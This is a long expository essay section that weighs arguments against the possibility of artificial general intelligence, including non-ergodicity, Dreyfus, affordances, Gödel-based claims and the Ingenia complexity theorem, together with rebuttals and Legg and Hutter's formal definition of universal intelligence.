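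Whether a system is too complex to model depends on what the model is required to do. Landgrebe and Smith accept this for machines. They say in a footnote that a steam engine is a logic system when it is considered only as an engine, but a complex system once the heat lost in its boiler is taken into account. Controlling a locomotive's speed doesn't require modelling every fluctuation in the boiler. Similarly, a brain might be complex in full detail and yet have some capacities, including intelligent ones, that a simpler model could reproduce. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that intelligence depends on the features that resist modelling. In their October 2026 paper, they describe the "formal core" of the argument as statistical and put most weight on non-ergodicity.

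### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic, for a given quantity, if the average of that quantity over one very long run equals its average over all possible runs. If Xₜ is the quantity at step t, and E[X] its average over all possible runs, then

(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T) / T → E[X] as T grows without limit.

Repeated tosses of one fair coin are ergodic. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the average over a long series of tosses approaches 0.5, and so does the average over many people who each toss once. The process is non-ergodic if a player instead draws a coin from a bag containing one with two heads and one with two tails, then keeps tossing it. The average over all possible draws is still 0.5, but any single series averages either 1 or 0.

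Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once, in either order, ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their starting wealth. A typical player's wealth is therefore multiplied by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

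The gap between the mean and the median grows over time. After 100 rounds, the mean wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times the stake. The median player has won 50 rounds and lost 50, and has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the stake. A player needs at least 56 wins to finish ahead, and only about 14% of players manage it. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly 1 player in 60,000 who wins 71 rounds or more. With 71 wins, a stake of £1 becomes about £1.2 million. After 1,000 rounds, only about 1 player in 7,000 is still ahead. The average over all players is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them, which is what non-ergodicity in wealth means.

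### From the gamble to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning fails for a similar reason. A program learns by reducing its average error on n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to the input xᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how serious the mistake is. Users, however, care about the expected error on future inputs. Past errors are a sound basis for estimating future ones if both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, meaning each kind of input is as likely to appear later as it was before.

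Suppose a spam filter gets 20 out of 1,000 test emails wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the test emails are a random sample of those the filter will meet, the error rate measured in a test of this size will differ from the true rate by more than five percentage points at most 1.4% of the time. This calculation no longer applies if spammers then change their methods, which statisticians call a distribution shift. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets will always differ from those in its training data. However well it did in training and testing, it would have "no guarantee as to future performance".

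The gamble shows that non-ergodicity alone does not lead to this result. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the chance of winning is ½ in every round. Anyone who knows this can calculate the exact probability of every possible fortune after any number of rounds, which is how the figures above were worked out. A program could also use 10,000 recorded rounds to estimate the chance of winning, usually to within one percentage point, and the estimate would be just as good for later rounds. The program does have to track the right quantity, such as the ratio of each round's wealth to the last, whose possible values stay the same throughout the game. If it learned only from levels of wealth, the player's fortune would soon fall below any in its data.

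The coins in the bag are a simpler example of the same point, because a single toss reveals all the later ones. Conversations can be non-ergodic in this harmless way. In a collection that is half English and half French, most conversations stay in one language and never approach the collection's even mix, but a model can infer which language to use from the first sentence. Distribution shift can also happen in an ergodic process. A camera system trained only on daytime images may fail at night, even though day and night alternate regularly.

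Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection about the gamble and reply that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they say lack regularity, meaning recurrent patterns. They are right that people's lives are much less regular than a game with two outcomes and fixed odds. But this reply makes their argument depend on a lack of patterns, which is not part of their definition of ergodicity, instead of on non-ergodicity, which the gamble has too. Complex systems also do contain patterns. The 2021 paper lists breathing, heartbeats, sleep, and cycles of feeding and hunting, though it says that these cover only partial processes.

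Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a reason why intelligence depends on the whole system, including its irregular parts. They point out that drugs and brain diseases can impair thinking by disturbing only part of the brain. This shows that the human brain needs those parts to work properly, but not that a machine would have to reproduce them. Similarly, a broken wing stops a bird from flying, but that doesn't mean aircraft must flap their wings.

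### How much a shift matters

Landgrebe and Smith write the condition for a shift as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, where D₀ stands for training and D₁ for later use. Read as a statement about sets of situations, it means that the machine will meet at least one situation its training did not include. This condition is very easy to satisfy. Machine translation satisfies it because people keep writing about new events in new slang, yet Landgrebe and Smith count translation among AI's "tremendous successes". The condition therefore cannot explain why AI could succeed at translation but not achieve general intelligence.

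The effect of a shift depends on its size and on how the machine handles the new cases. If 90% of future emails resemble the test emails and 10% are of an entirely new kind, the spam filter's expected error rate is at most 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%, even if it gets every email of the new kind wrong. Nobody can calculate such a limit for human life as a whole, because nobody knows how many of its situations will be of an entirely new kind. That is a good reason to distrust guarantees, and a serious problem wherever a rare failure would be disastrous. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a machine will fail. People have no guarantee either, and even experienced investors can make bad decisions when markets change.

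At one point, Landgrebe and Smith make a much stronger prediction, that machines will fail whenever they encounter sequences of tokens that were not in their training data. This prediction conflates two kinds of novelty. A sentence can be new because nobody has written it before, even if it follows familiar patterns. Almost every long passage is new in this sense, so a language model that could not handle such sequences could hardly hold a conversation. A situation can also be new in the sense that following familiar patterns leads to mistakes. Machines do fail in such situations, but to support their argument, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that machines can never learn to avoid enough of these failures.

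The 2021 paper illustrates the problem with a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco. A flock of birds might fly low over the road while a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian might stumble through dense fog. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can collect adequate training data for such surroundings. Since 2023, however, Waymo's cars have carried paying passengers there without a human driver. A car can often respond sensibly to a combination of events it has never met by recognising a familiar part of it, such as an obstacle ahead. The commercial service shows that a machine can work usefully among complex systems without data on every such combination, although driving is a narrow task and the service does not prove that the cars can handle every emergency.

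Landgrebe and Smith hold that people differ from machines here because the brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation". But an adult brings years of experience to any new situation, and a brain that evolution shaped over a much longer period. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody knows how to give a machine the drive to survive, or how to recreate evolutionary pressure outside artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. They add that evolution is more complex than intelligence, so anyone able to emulate evolution would find it easier to emulate intelligence directly.

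This last point assumes that running a process is at least as hard as modelling what it produces. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer is a counterexample, because it was easy to run but very hard to predict from its answers. Training a neural network is also much simpler than explaining the resulting network. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can recreate natural evolution, it does not follow that people need a model of intelligence before they can set up a process that produces it.

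### Dreyfus and the background of human skill

The idea that human competence goes beyond any explicit description has a long history in AI. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI of the time, which mostly applied logical rules to symbols. He thought people seldom act by consulting rules and instead rely on a background of skills and a sense of what matters in a situation, both of which they acquire by having a body, growing up and taking part in a culture.

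Anyone who tries to write this background down as rules runs into a regress. For example, a driver might follow a rule to brake when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may be chasing it. The rule needs an exception for when a lorry is too close behind, and that exception needs its own exception for when the child is already in view. The driver also has to ignore countless irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the ball. Further rules could specify which facts are relevant, but the driver would then need to know when those rules apply. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of specifying what is relevant.

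Landgrebe and Smith say that Dreyfus was right, but that their own case rests on the mathematics of complex systems rather than on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, as his did. They come closer to him in their October 2026 paper, which describes a practical intelligence that works below the level of consciousness. They say machines can never acquire this intelligence because nobody could ever supply suitable training data.

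The standard reply to Dreyfus is that his argument applies to hand-written rules and not to learning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a widely used AI textbook, suggested that his book should have been called "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do". A neural network can learn which features of a scene matter without anyone listing them, much as Turing had suggested that a machine might learn things its teacher could not explain. Practical skills can also produce training data, so nobody has to put them into words. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, who are sceptical of AGI, describe how a four-legged robot can learn to walk from the forces it senses through its legs. The reply is weaker against Dreyfus's claim about bodies and culture than against his claim about rules, because it is not yet known how much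 of a human upbringing a machine can learn from recordings or from its own movements.

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland places Landgrebe and Smith in the same tradition as Dreyfus and endorses their argument against AGI. One example Fjelland takes from their book is the length of a pause in conversation. The right length differs between a memorial dinner, a cocktail party and an argument among Parisian intellectuals, so choosing it requires understanding the whole situation. Another is that nobody can model even an archaeum, a primitive single-celled organism, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact in it. But Fjelland rejects the book's reassuring title, because machines without general intelligence could still do serious harm, for example by causing people to lose abilities they no longer use.

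Fjelland summarizes the argument as the claim that nobody can construct a *complete* model of a complex system. That is very plausible, but the book's own standard requires only an adequate model. Biologists can predict how fast a colony of microbes will grow without tracking every molecule. Similarly, a program that talks to people needs to pause for a suitable time, but it does not need a complete theory of pauses. It might learn how long to pause from recordings that show enough of the setting.

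Fjelland also argues that chatbots will always be unreliable because a computer is not in the world and so cannot distinguish an object from a representation of it. This objection is strongest against programs that deal only with text. A robot that reaches for a cup and grasps nothing gets evidence that its representation was wrong.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Roli and colleagues base their argument on biology, starting from the idea of an affordance, which the psychologist James Gibson introduced in 1966. An affordance is something in an organism's surroundings that helps or hinders it in pursuing its goals. For instance, a step lets a person climb, and a locked door keeps them out. Whether something is an affordance depends on what the organism wants and can do, both of which change as it acts.

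People constantly find new affordances in familiar objects. A screwdriver can open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. A cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag can plug a leaking ceiling, held in place with duct tape. A car's engine block can become a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list an object's uses in advance, though they do not claim that there are infinitely many. They also argue that one use does not imply another. For example, knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell anyone that its corners can break a coconut.

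Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can work only with an "ontology", a set of categories, properties and relations that its designers have fixed explicitly or implicitly. It can recombine these in a vast number of ways, like a child with Lego bricks. Organisms can also do the equivalent of cutting the bricks up and taping them together. They conclude that, because algorithms cannot find new affordances, AGI is impossible "in the current algorithmic frame of AI research". This conclusion is narrower than Landgrebe and Smith's because it leaves open that engineers might build general intelligence from living cells.

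Giving the algorithm a body would not help, in their view. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block. Moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would not recognize that these properties matter and the block's position does not. If the solution takes several steps, none of which brings an obvious improvement, the robot cannot tell that it is getting closer and can succeed only by luck.

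Long sequences of unrewarded steps are a real difficulty, for animals as well as robots. But a robot that already knows something about hard objects and brittle shells need not start from random movements. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could work out how to use the engine block if it knew that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They object that this use would not be new, because the program's premises already contained it. By that standard, a person who reasons from the same three facts discovers nothing new either.

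They also consider the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody has specified. They answer that designers still choose the variables in the data and the score that training improves, so the ontology is still implicitly fixed. But a fixed form of input does not determine what a system can learn to recognise. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and the same grid can show a screwdriver, a leaking ceiling or an object that nobody has invented yet. Human eyes have only a few types of light-sensitive cell, yet people still form new concepts.

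The step from an open-ended list of uses to a limit on computation is also doubtful. Nobody can write down all the prime numbers, yet a short program can test whether any given number is prime. Similarly, a machine might judge whether an object would serve a purpose without a list of all the object's uses. Roli and colleagues go further and say that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable. To prove this, they would have to define a function from situations to behaviour and show that no Turing machine can compute it. But their argument depends on the claim that the possibilities have no definite specification, and without one the function cannot be defined.

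The whole argument rests on the claim that algorithms cannot want anything. An organism maintains and repairs itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and its actions arise partly from its own internal organisation and history. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that a language model already has an internal history in its trained weights and the text it has read so far. This answers the point about history but not the one about self-maintenance, since a language model does nothing to keep itself going.

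Whether self-maintenance matters depends on what AGI has to do. Roli and colleagues adopt a definition of general intelligence that includes setting one's own goals, which makes their conclusion easier to reach. If AGI means a machine that can do the range of cognitive work humans can, people could give it goals. It would still have to choose intermediate goals, such as finding something hard enough to crack a coconut, but those follow from the task and do not require the machine to care about its own survival.

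## Proofs from logic and computational complexity

Two other arguments against AGI start from theorems, unlike that of Roli and colleagues. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that no computer can match the human mind. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued from computational complexity theory that nobody can build human-like AI with realistic resources. Critics of both arguments mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies about people.

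### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a computer can check whether a series of lines is a proof. A computer can therefore list the system's theorems by going through every possible series of symbols and keeping the last line of each valid proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

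In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that formal systems cannot settle every question about whole numbers. In J. B. Rosser's 1936 version of the result, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement undecided, proving neither it nor its negation.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For a system F, he constructed an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, then G would be false. F could also prove, by calculation, that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

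Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. F can reproduce the reasoning above, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible.

These results limit each formal system separately and do not identify a truth that no system can prove. Adding G to F as an axiom produces a larger system that proves G in one line but has an undecided statement of its own. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on changing ideas about computing, recounts that many people nevertheless concluded that computers cannot do mathematics and that human creativity is not computable.

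### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a computer program can establish exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. The statements that the program can establish are the theorems of some formal system F.
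3. If F is consistent, its statement G is true, but F cannot prove it.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish a truth that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Since F could be any program's system, no program would be equivalent to the mathematician. Lucas presented this as a contest in which someone proposes a machine as a model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas replies with a statement the machine cannot prove. If the proposer adds that statement to the machine, Lucas finds the corresponding statement for the improved machine.

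Penrose stated his conclusion more cautiously, writing that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find out what is true. A sound procedure yields only true statements. Penrose inferred that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and looked for them in a future theory uniting quantum mechanics and gravity. If he is right, the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis is false. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that, even then, human thought could be computation in some wider sense, though not of a kind that a Turing machine can carry out.

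The argument is still used. The blog essay *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), for example, cites Lucas and Penrose among its reasons for rejecting both the computational theory of mind and AGI.

### Whether people can know that they are consistent

The argument's weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 and pointed out that the machine can prove the same conditional statement. The mathematician can outdo the machine only by also knowing that F is consistent.

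Mathematicians have good reasons to think that some systems are consistent. Almost all of them accept the usual axioms of arithmetic as true, and true statements cannot contradict each other. But the F in the argument would have to cover everything that a mathematician could establish. If it came from a program modelled on a brain, it might have no readable axioms, and then nobody could tell by inspection whether it was consistent. Mathematicians have also been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on a short list of logical axioms that seemed evident to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

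Penrose's use of "knowably" is open to the same objection, because mathematicians might be using a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that no human mind could ever solve, but his theorems do not determine which is true.

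People can also face statements they cannot consistently affirm. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an example in 1962, roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by saying so. The difficulty comes from the sentence's reference to Lucas and would arise whether or not he were a machine.

Turing had already questioned the assumption of consistency. In a 1947 lecture he said that a machine that has to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem limits only systems that never contradict themselves, but mathematicians make mistakes and later correct them. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1, while people who discover a contradiction give up some of what they believed. An inconsistent system does prove every statement if it applies the standard rules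 of logic without restriction, but a program can also check its earlier conclusions and withdraw some of them.

The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* in 1995 and found several technical errors in its use of logic. He agreed with Penrose that understanding is essential to mathematics, but denied that Gödel's theorems show this. He also objected to treating mathematicians as if they generated theorems mechanically from axioms. They look for proofs by trial and error, analogy and insight, even if a formal system could express the proofs they eventually find. Computers need not deduce their answers from axioms either. A neural network applies exact rules of arithmetic to its internal numbers, but it doesn't deduce its answers from those rules. It can therefore give contradictory answers to two mathematical questions without making an arithmetic error.

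### A machine that people trust

A recent theorem clarifies the role of consistency. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers an AI system that is asked whether a computer program eventually stops on every input. The system can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain. It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution. The paper proves that no system can have all three properties.

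The proof uses a program, Q, whose input consists of another program P and a record T of the steps that A might take in examining P. Q first checks whether T is a possible record. If it is, and T ends with the answer "well-behaved", Q runs P on the same input and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise, Q stops immediately.

If A is accurate, Q is well-behaved, because Q runs P only after A has correctly found that P always stops. But A can never report that Q is well-behaved. If it did, someone could give Q its own code together with the record of A's examination. Q would then have to run itself on that same input and give a different output from the one it gives, which is impossible. People who trust A can conclude from this reasoning that Q is well-behaved, even though A can only abstain.

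The theorem does not separate people from machines. People reach the answer by assuming that A is accurate, and a second program that starts from the same assumption can reach it too. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim otherwise, and say their aim differs from that of Lucas and Penrose. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since failing on one specially constructed program disqualifies a system. They prove a similar result for systems that answer with probabilities, if those probabilities match how often the programs stop. A system that made mistakes about as often as people do could still be useful across the whole range of human work without meeting either standard.

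### Proofs checked by computer

Lucas and Penrose claimed that for every machine, there is at least one truth that people can establish and the machine cannot. The proof checker Lean has verified AI-written proofs of long-open statements, but these do not refute the claim. Lean checks every step against the rules of a fixed formal system, so each proof it accepts belongs to that system, and neither Lucas nor Penrose denied that a machine could find such proofs. A list of theorems that machines have proved cannot rule out a truth that they miss and people can establish.

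Lean's limits do not support them either. If Lean's formal system is consistent, it cannot prove the corresponding statement G. But people can be sure G is true only if they are sure the system is consistent, and any proof of its consistency needs assumptions from outside it. A computer can also work from those assumptions. In 1986, Natarajan Shankar even used an earlier proof checker to check Gödel's own argument. AI-written proofs do refute the cruder claim that incompleteness prevents computers from doing original mathematics.

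### Learning to behave like a person

The Gödelian argument would apply even to a machine with unlimited memory and time, whereas van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue from limited resources in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but argue that finding one is intractable. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI from examples of human behaviour.

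Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. A string of n zeros and ones describes the situation, and a string of m zeros and ones describes the behaviour. For each situation there is a set Bₛ of behaviours that a person might display, out of the set B of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a probability distribution D, but the finished program must fit into a memory of size K. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

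Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. ε(n) and δ(n) only have to be "non-negligible", which means that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If four of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 0.39% of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², a program that succeeds 0.40% of the time is good enough, and Dr Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program occasionally.

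She has other advantages over real engineers. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any present or future learning method at no cost, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the real problem must be at least as hard.

### The proof of the Ingenia theorem

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no NP-hard problem has a fast solution method, but nobody has proved it.

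The Ingenia theorem depends on an NP-hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to predict a single bit y from a string x of n bits. The solver can draw examples of x and y, and knows that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y correctly every time.
- No program of size at most k is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−a)), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

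The solver has to determine which case is true. If a is ½, the limit in the second case is about 50.1% for n = 100, and for n = 400 it exceeds 50% by less than one part in a million. The difficulty is in establishing whether a perfect program exists at all, not in telling a perfect program from a useless one. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this problem is NP-hard under reductions that may use random choices.

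Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Assume that a fast learning method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set the memory limit K equal to k.
3. Run the learning method on examples from this case, and test the resulting program on new examples.
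4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best test score.
5. If that program does non-negligibly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

When a perfect program exists, each run has a non-negligible chance of producing a program that does better than guessing, so at least one of many runs will almost certainly succeed. If the chance is 1% per run, for example, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. When no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than chance, the tests will almost certainly show that. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

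This is a contradiction only if NP contains problems that no fast randomised method can reliably solve. That assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies the more famous P ≠ NP. Both are widely believed but unproven, so the theorem is conditional.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind. They argue that engineers have limited time and so cannot have solved AI-by-Learning. On this view, existing systems are "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests, and they will remain wrong in exponentially many situations however much they improve. Van Rooij and colleagues extend the conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They also reject building these abilities separately and combining them as a solution, because a fast way of doing so would solve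 the original problem.

Their main purpose is to stop cognitive scientists from treating AI systems as models of people. They still regard computation as a useful way to understand the mind, and propose testing theories with mathematical analysis and simulations, without trying to build a mind. Much of this advice would be reasonable even without the theorem, since a program can match human answers by a very different process.

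The prediction about what engineers can build does not follow from NP-hardness alone, because NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with n and does not give the size at which a problem becomes impractical. For example, the number of steps in a method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps grows exponentially, but is still only 1,024 when n = 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues count human life among the cases where n is too large, but the theorem does not give the threshold.

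The theorem is also about reproducing human behaviour, which is a different aim from doing human work. A chess program can beat every human player without choosing the moves people would. An engineer who can let the program practise against itself, or check its answers automatically, has information that is not available in AI-by-Learning.

### Whether human data are arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a more basic gap. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of human behaviour in different situations, but their proof lets D be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. A learning method might work on human data but fail on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, and the fourth and fifth steps of the proof would then give no reliable answer. The proof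 therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

Guerzhoy tests the reasoning by replacing human behaviour with other data. If D described ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show, the mathematics would be unchanged, so the same reasoning would show that learning to classify the images is intractable. A neural network did this successfully in 2012. Because that success could be attributed to luck on an intractable problem, Guerzhoy adds the simpler task of telling images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. The reasoning would make this task intractable too, but a few lines of code can do it by averaging the pixels and comparing the result with 128, so the reasoning must contain an error.

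The mistake is to apply a result about the worst case to one particular case. Another NP-hard problem, SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. But if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most two variables, such as "A or not B", a computer can always decide quickly. Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore requires examining that formula. Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, discusses an earlier complexity argument that the writer Ramez Naam made about protein folding. Simplified versions of protein folding are NP-hard, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structures of many natural proteins accurately.

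Hirahara's construction shows how special the hard cases can be. When a perfect program exists there, it follows a very simple rule of checking certain bits of x and outputting 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For five-bit strings, the rule might use the first, third and fourth bits. Given 11100, it finds two 1s among them and outputs 0. A list of n zeros and ones can record which bits count, and each example gives an equation about that list. Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits is easy, because a computer can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, a standard method. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program could express the rule.

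With enough examples and enough memory for the list, a learner could therefore predict y in these cases. For strings a million bits long, the list takes only 125 kilobytes. The Ingenia theorem still holds as a statement about all memory limits and all lengths of x, since longer strings give new hard cases for any fixed limit. But the cases it depends on are hard because program size is restricted, so they are not evidence that predicting people requires astronomical resources. Other results, based on cryptographic assumptions, show that some efficient rules are hard to learn even when the learner may use a larger program. These results also leave open whether human behaviour follows such rules.

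### Inductive bias and attempts to repair the proof

A learning method does well on some data because it has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Convolutional neural networks, which succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image. This suits photographs, in which an object can appear almost anywhere. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no bias helps with every possible problem, but learning human behaviour is not a problem picked at random. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and most sentences follow a grammar. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find a suitable bias for AGI, but points out that nobody has proved that they won't.

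A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour exactly in mathematical terms and then show that this behaviour is hard to learn. Saying that people behave in almost arbitrary ways would not be enough, because the proof allows distributions that do not resemble ordinary human behaviour. In some of them, every "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can practically reverse it.

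One possible repair relies on the fact that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, so some records of human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the algorithms themselves. Guerzhoy replies that people write down intermediate steps because their working memory is small, and including those steps in the data may make learning much easier. People may also mostly carry out known algorithms, and the data could include the code for them.

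Removing the helpful information would make learning harder, but the result might have little to do with intelligence. For example, no machine or person could learn to predict text encrypted with a one-time pad (a secret list of random digits used only once) without having the pad. Repairing the proof would require finding behaviour that machines cannot learn and that matters for human-level ability.

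The claim that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real problem fails for a related reason. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier by removing errors from the data, but may have made it harder by requiring success on arbitrary data. Without comparing the two effects, nobody can say that the real problem is at least as hard as theirs.

Guerzhoy has also argued from evolution against intractability claims. If P ≠ NP and no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe this. The argument counts against the claim that human-level ability is intractable by any route, but it does not apply directly to AI-by-Learning, because evolution did not work from recordings of human behaviour.

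*Computational Brain & Behavior* published the Ingenia theorem and, in 2026, Guerzhoy's reply. Van Rooij and Guest stand by their conclusion. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they advise psychologists to regard AI systems as decoys and maintain that such systems "cannot scale".

Guerzhoy does not claim to show that a machine can learn human behaviour with realistic resources, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable. A proof in either direction would need facts about human behaviour that neither side has stated mathematically.

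## The case that general intelligence can be defined

Any proof that machines can or cannot have general intelligence needs an exact definition of the term. Some researchers have tried to define it in terms of computation alone, so that the definition applies equally to people, animals and programs. Others use human abilities as the standard and accept a less exact definition.

### Universal intelligence

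In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, looked for what definitions of intelligence by experts on human intelligence had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed this as a formula.

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. The agent's goal is represented by a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change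 its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this framework.

An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The rule need not be a program. It could describe a person pressing buttons.
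- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities some program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on one chosen universal Turing machine, the reference machine.
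- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

The measure covers infinitely many environments, so it cannot weight them all equally, and the no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not apply to it. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they reward people for preferring simple patterns, as weighting by simplicity does for agents.

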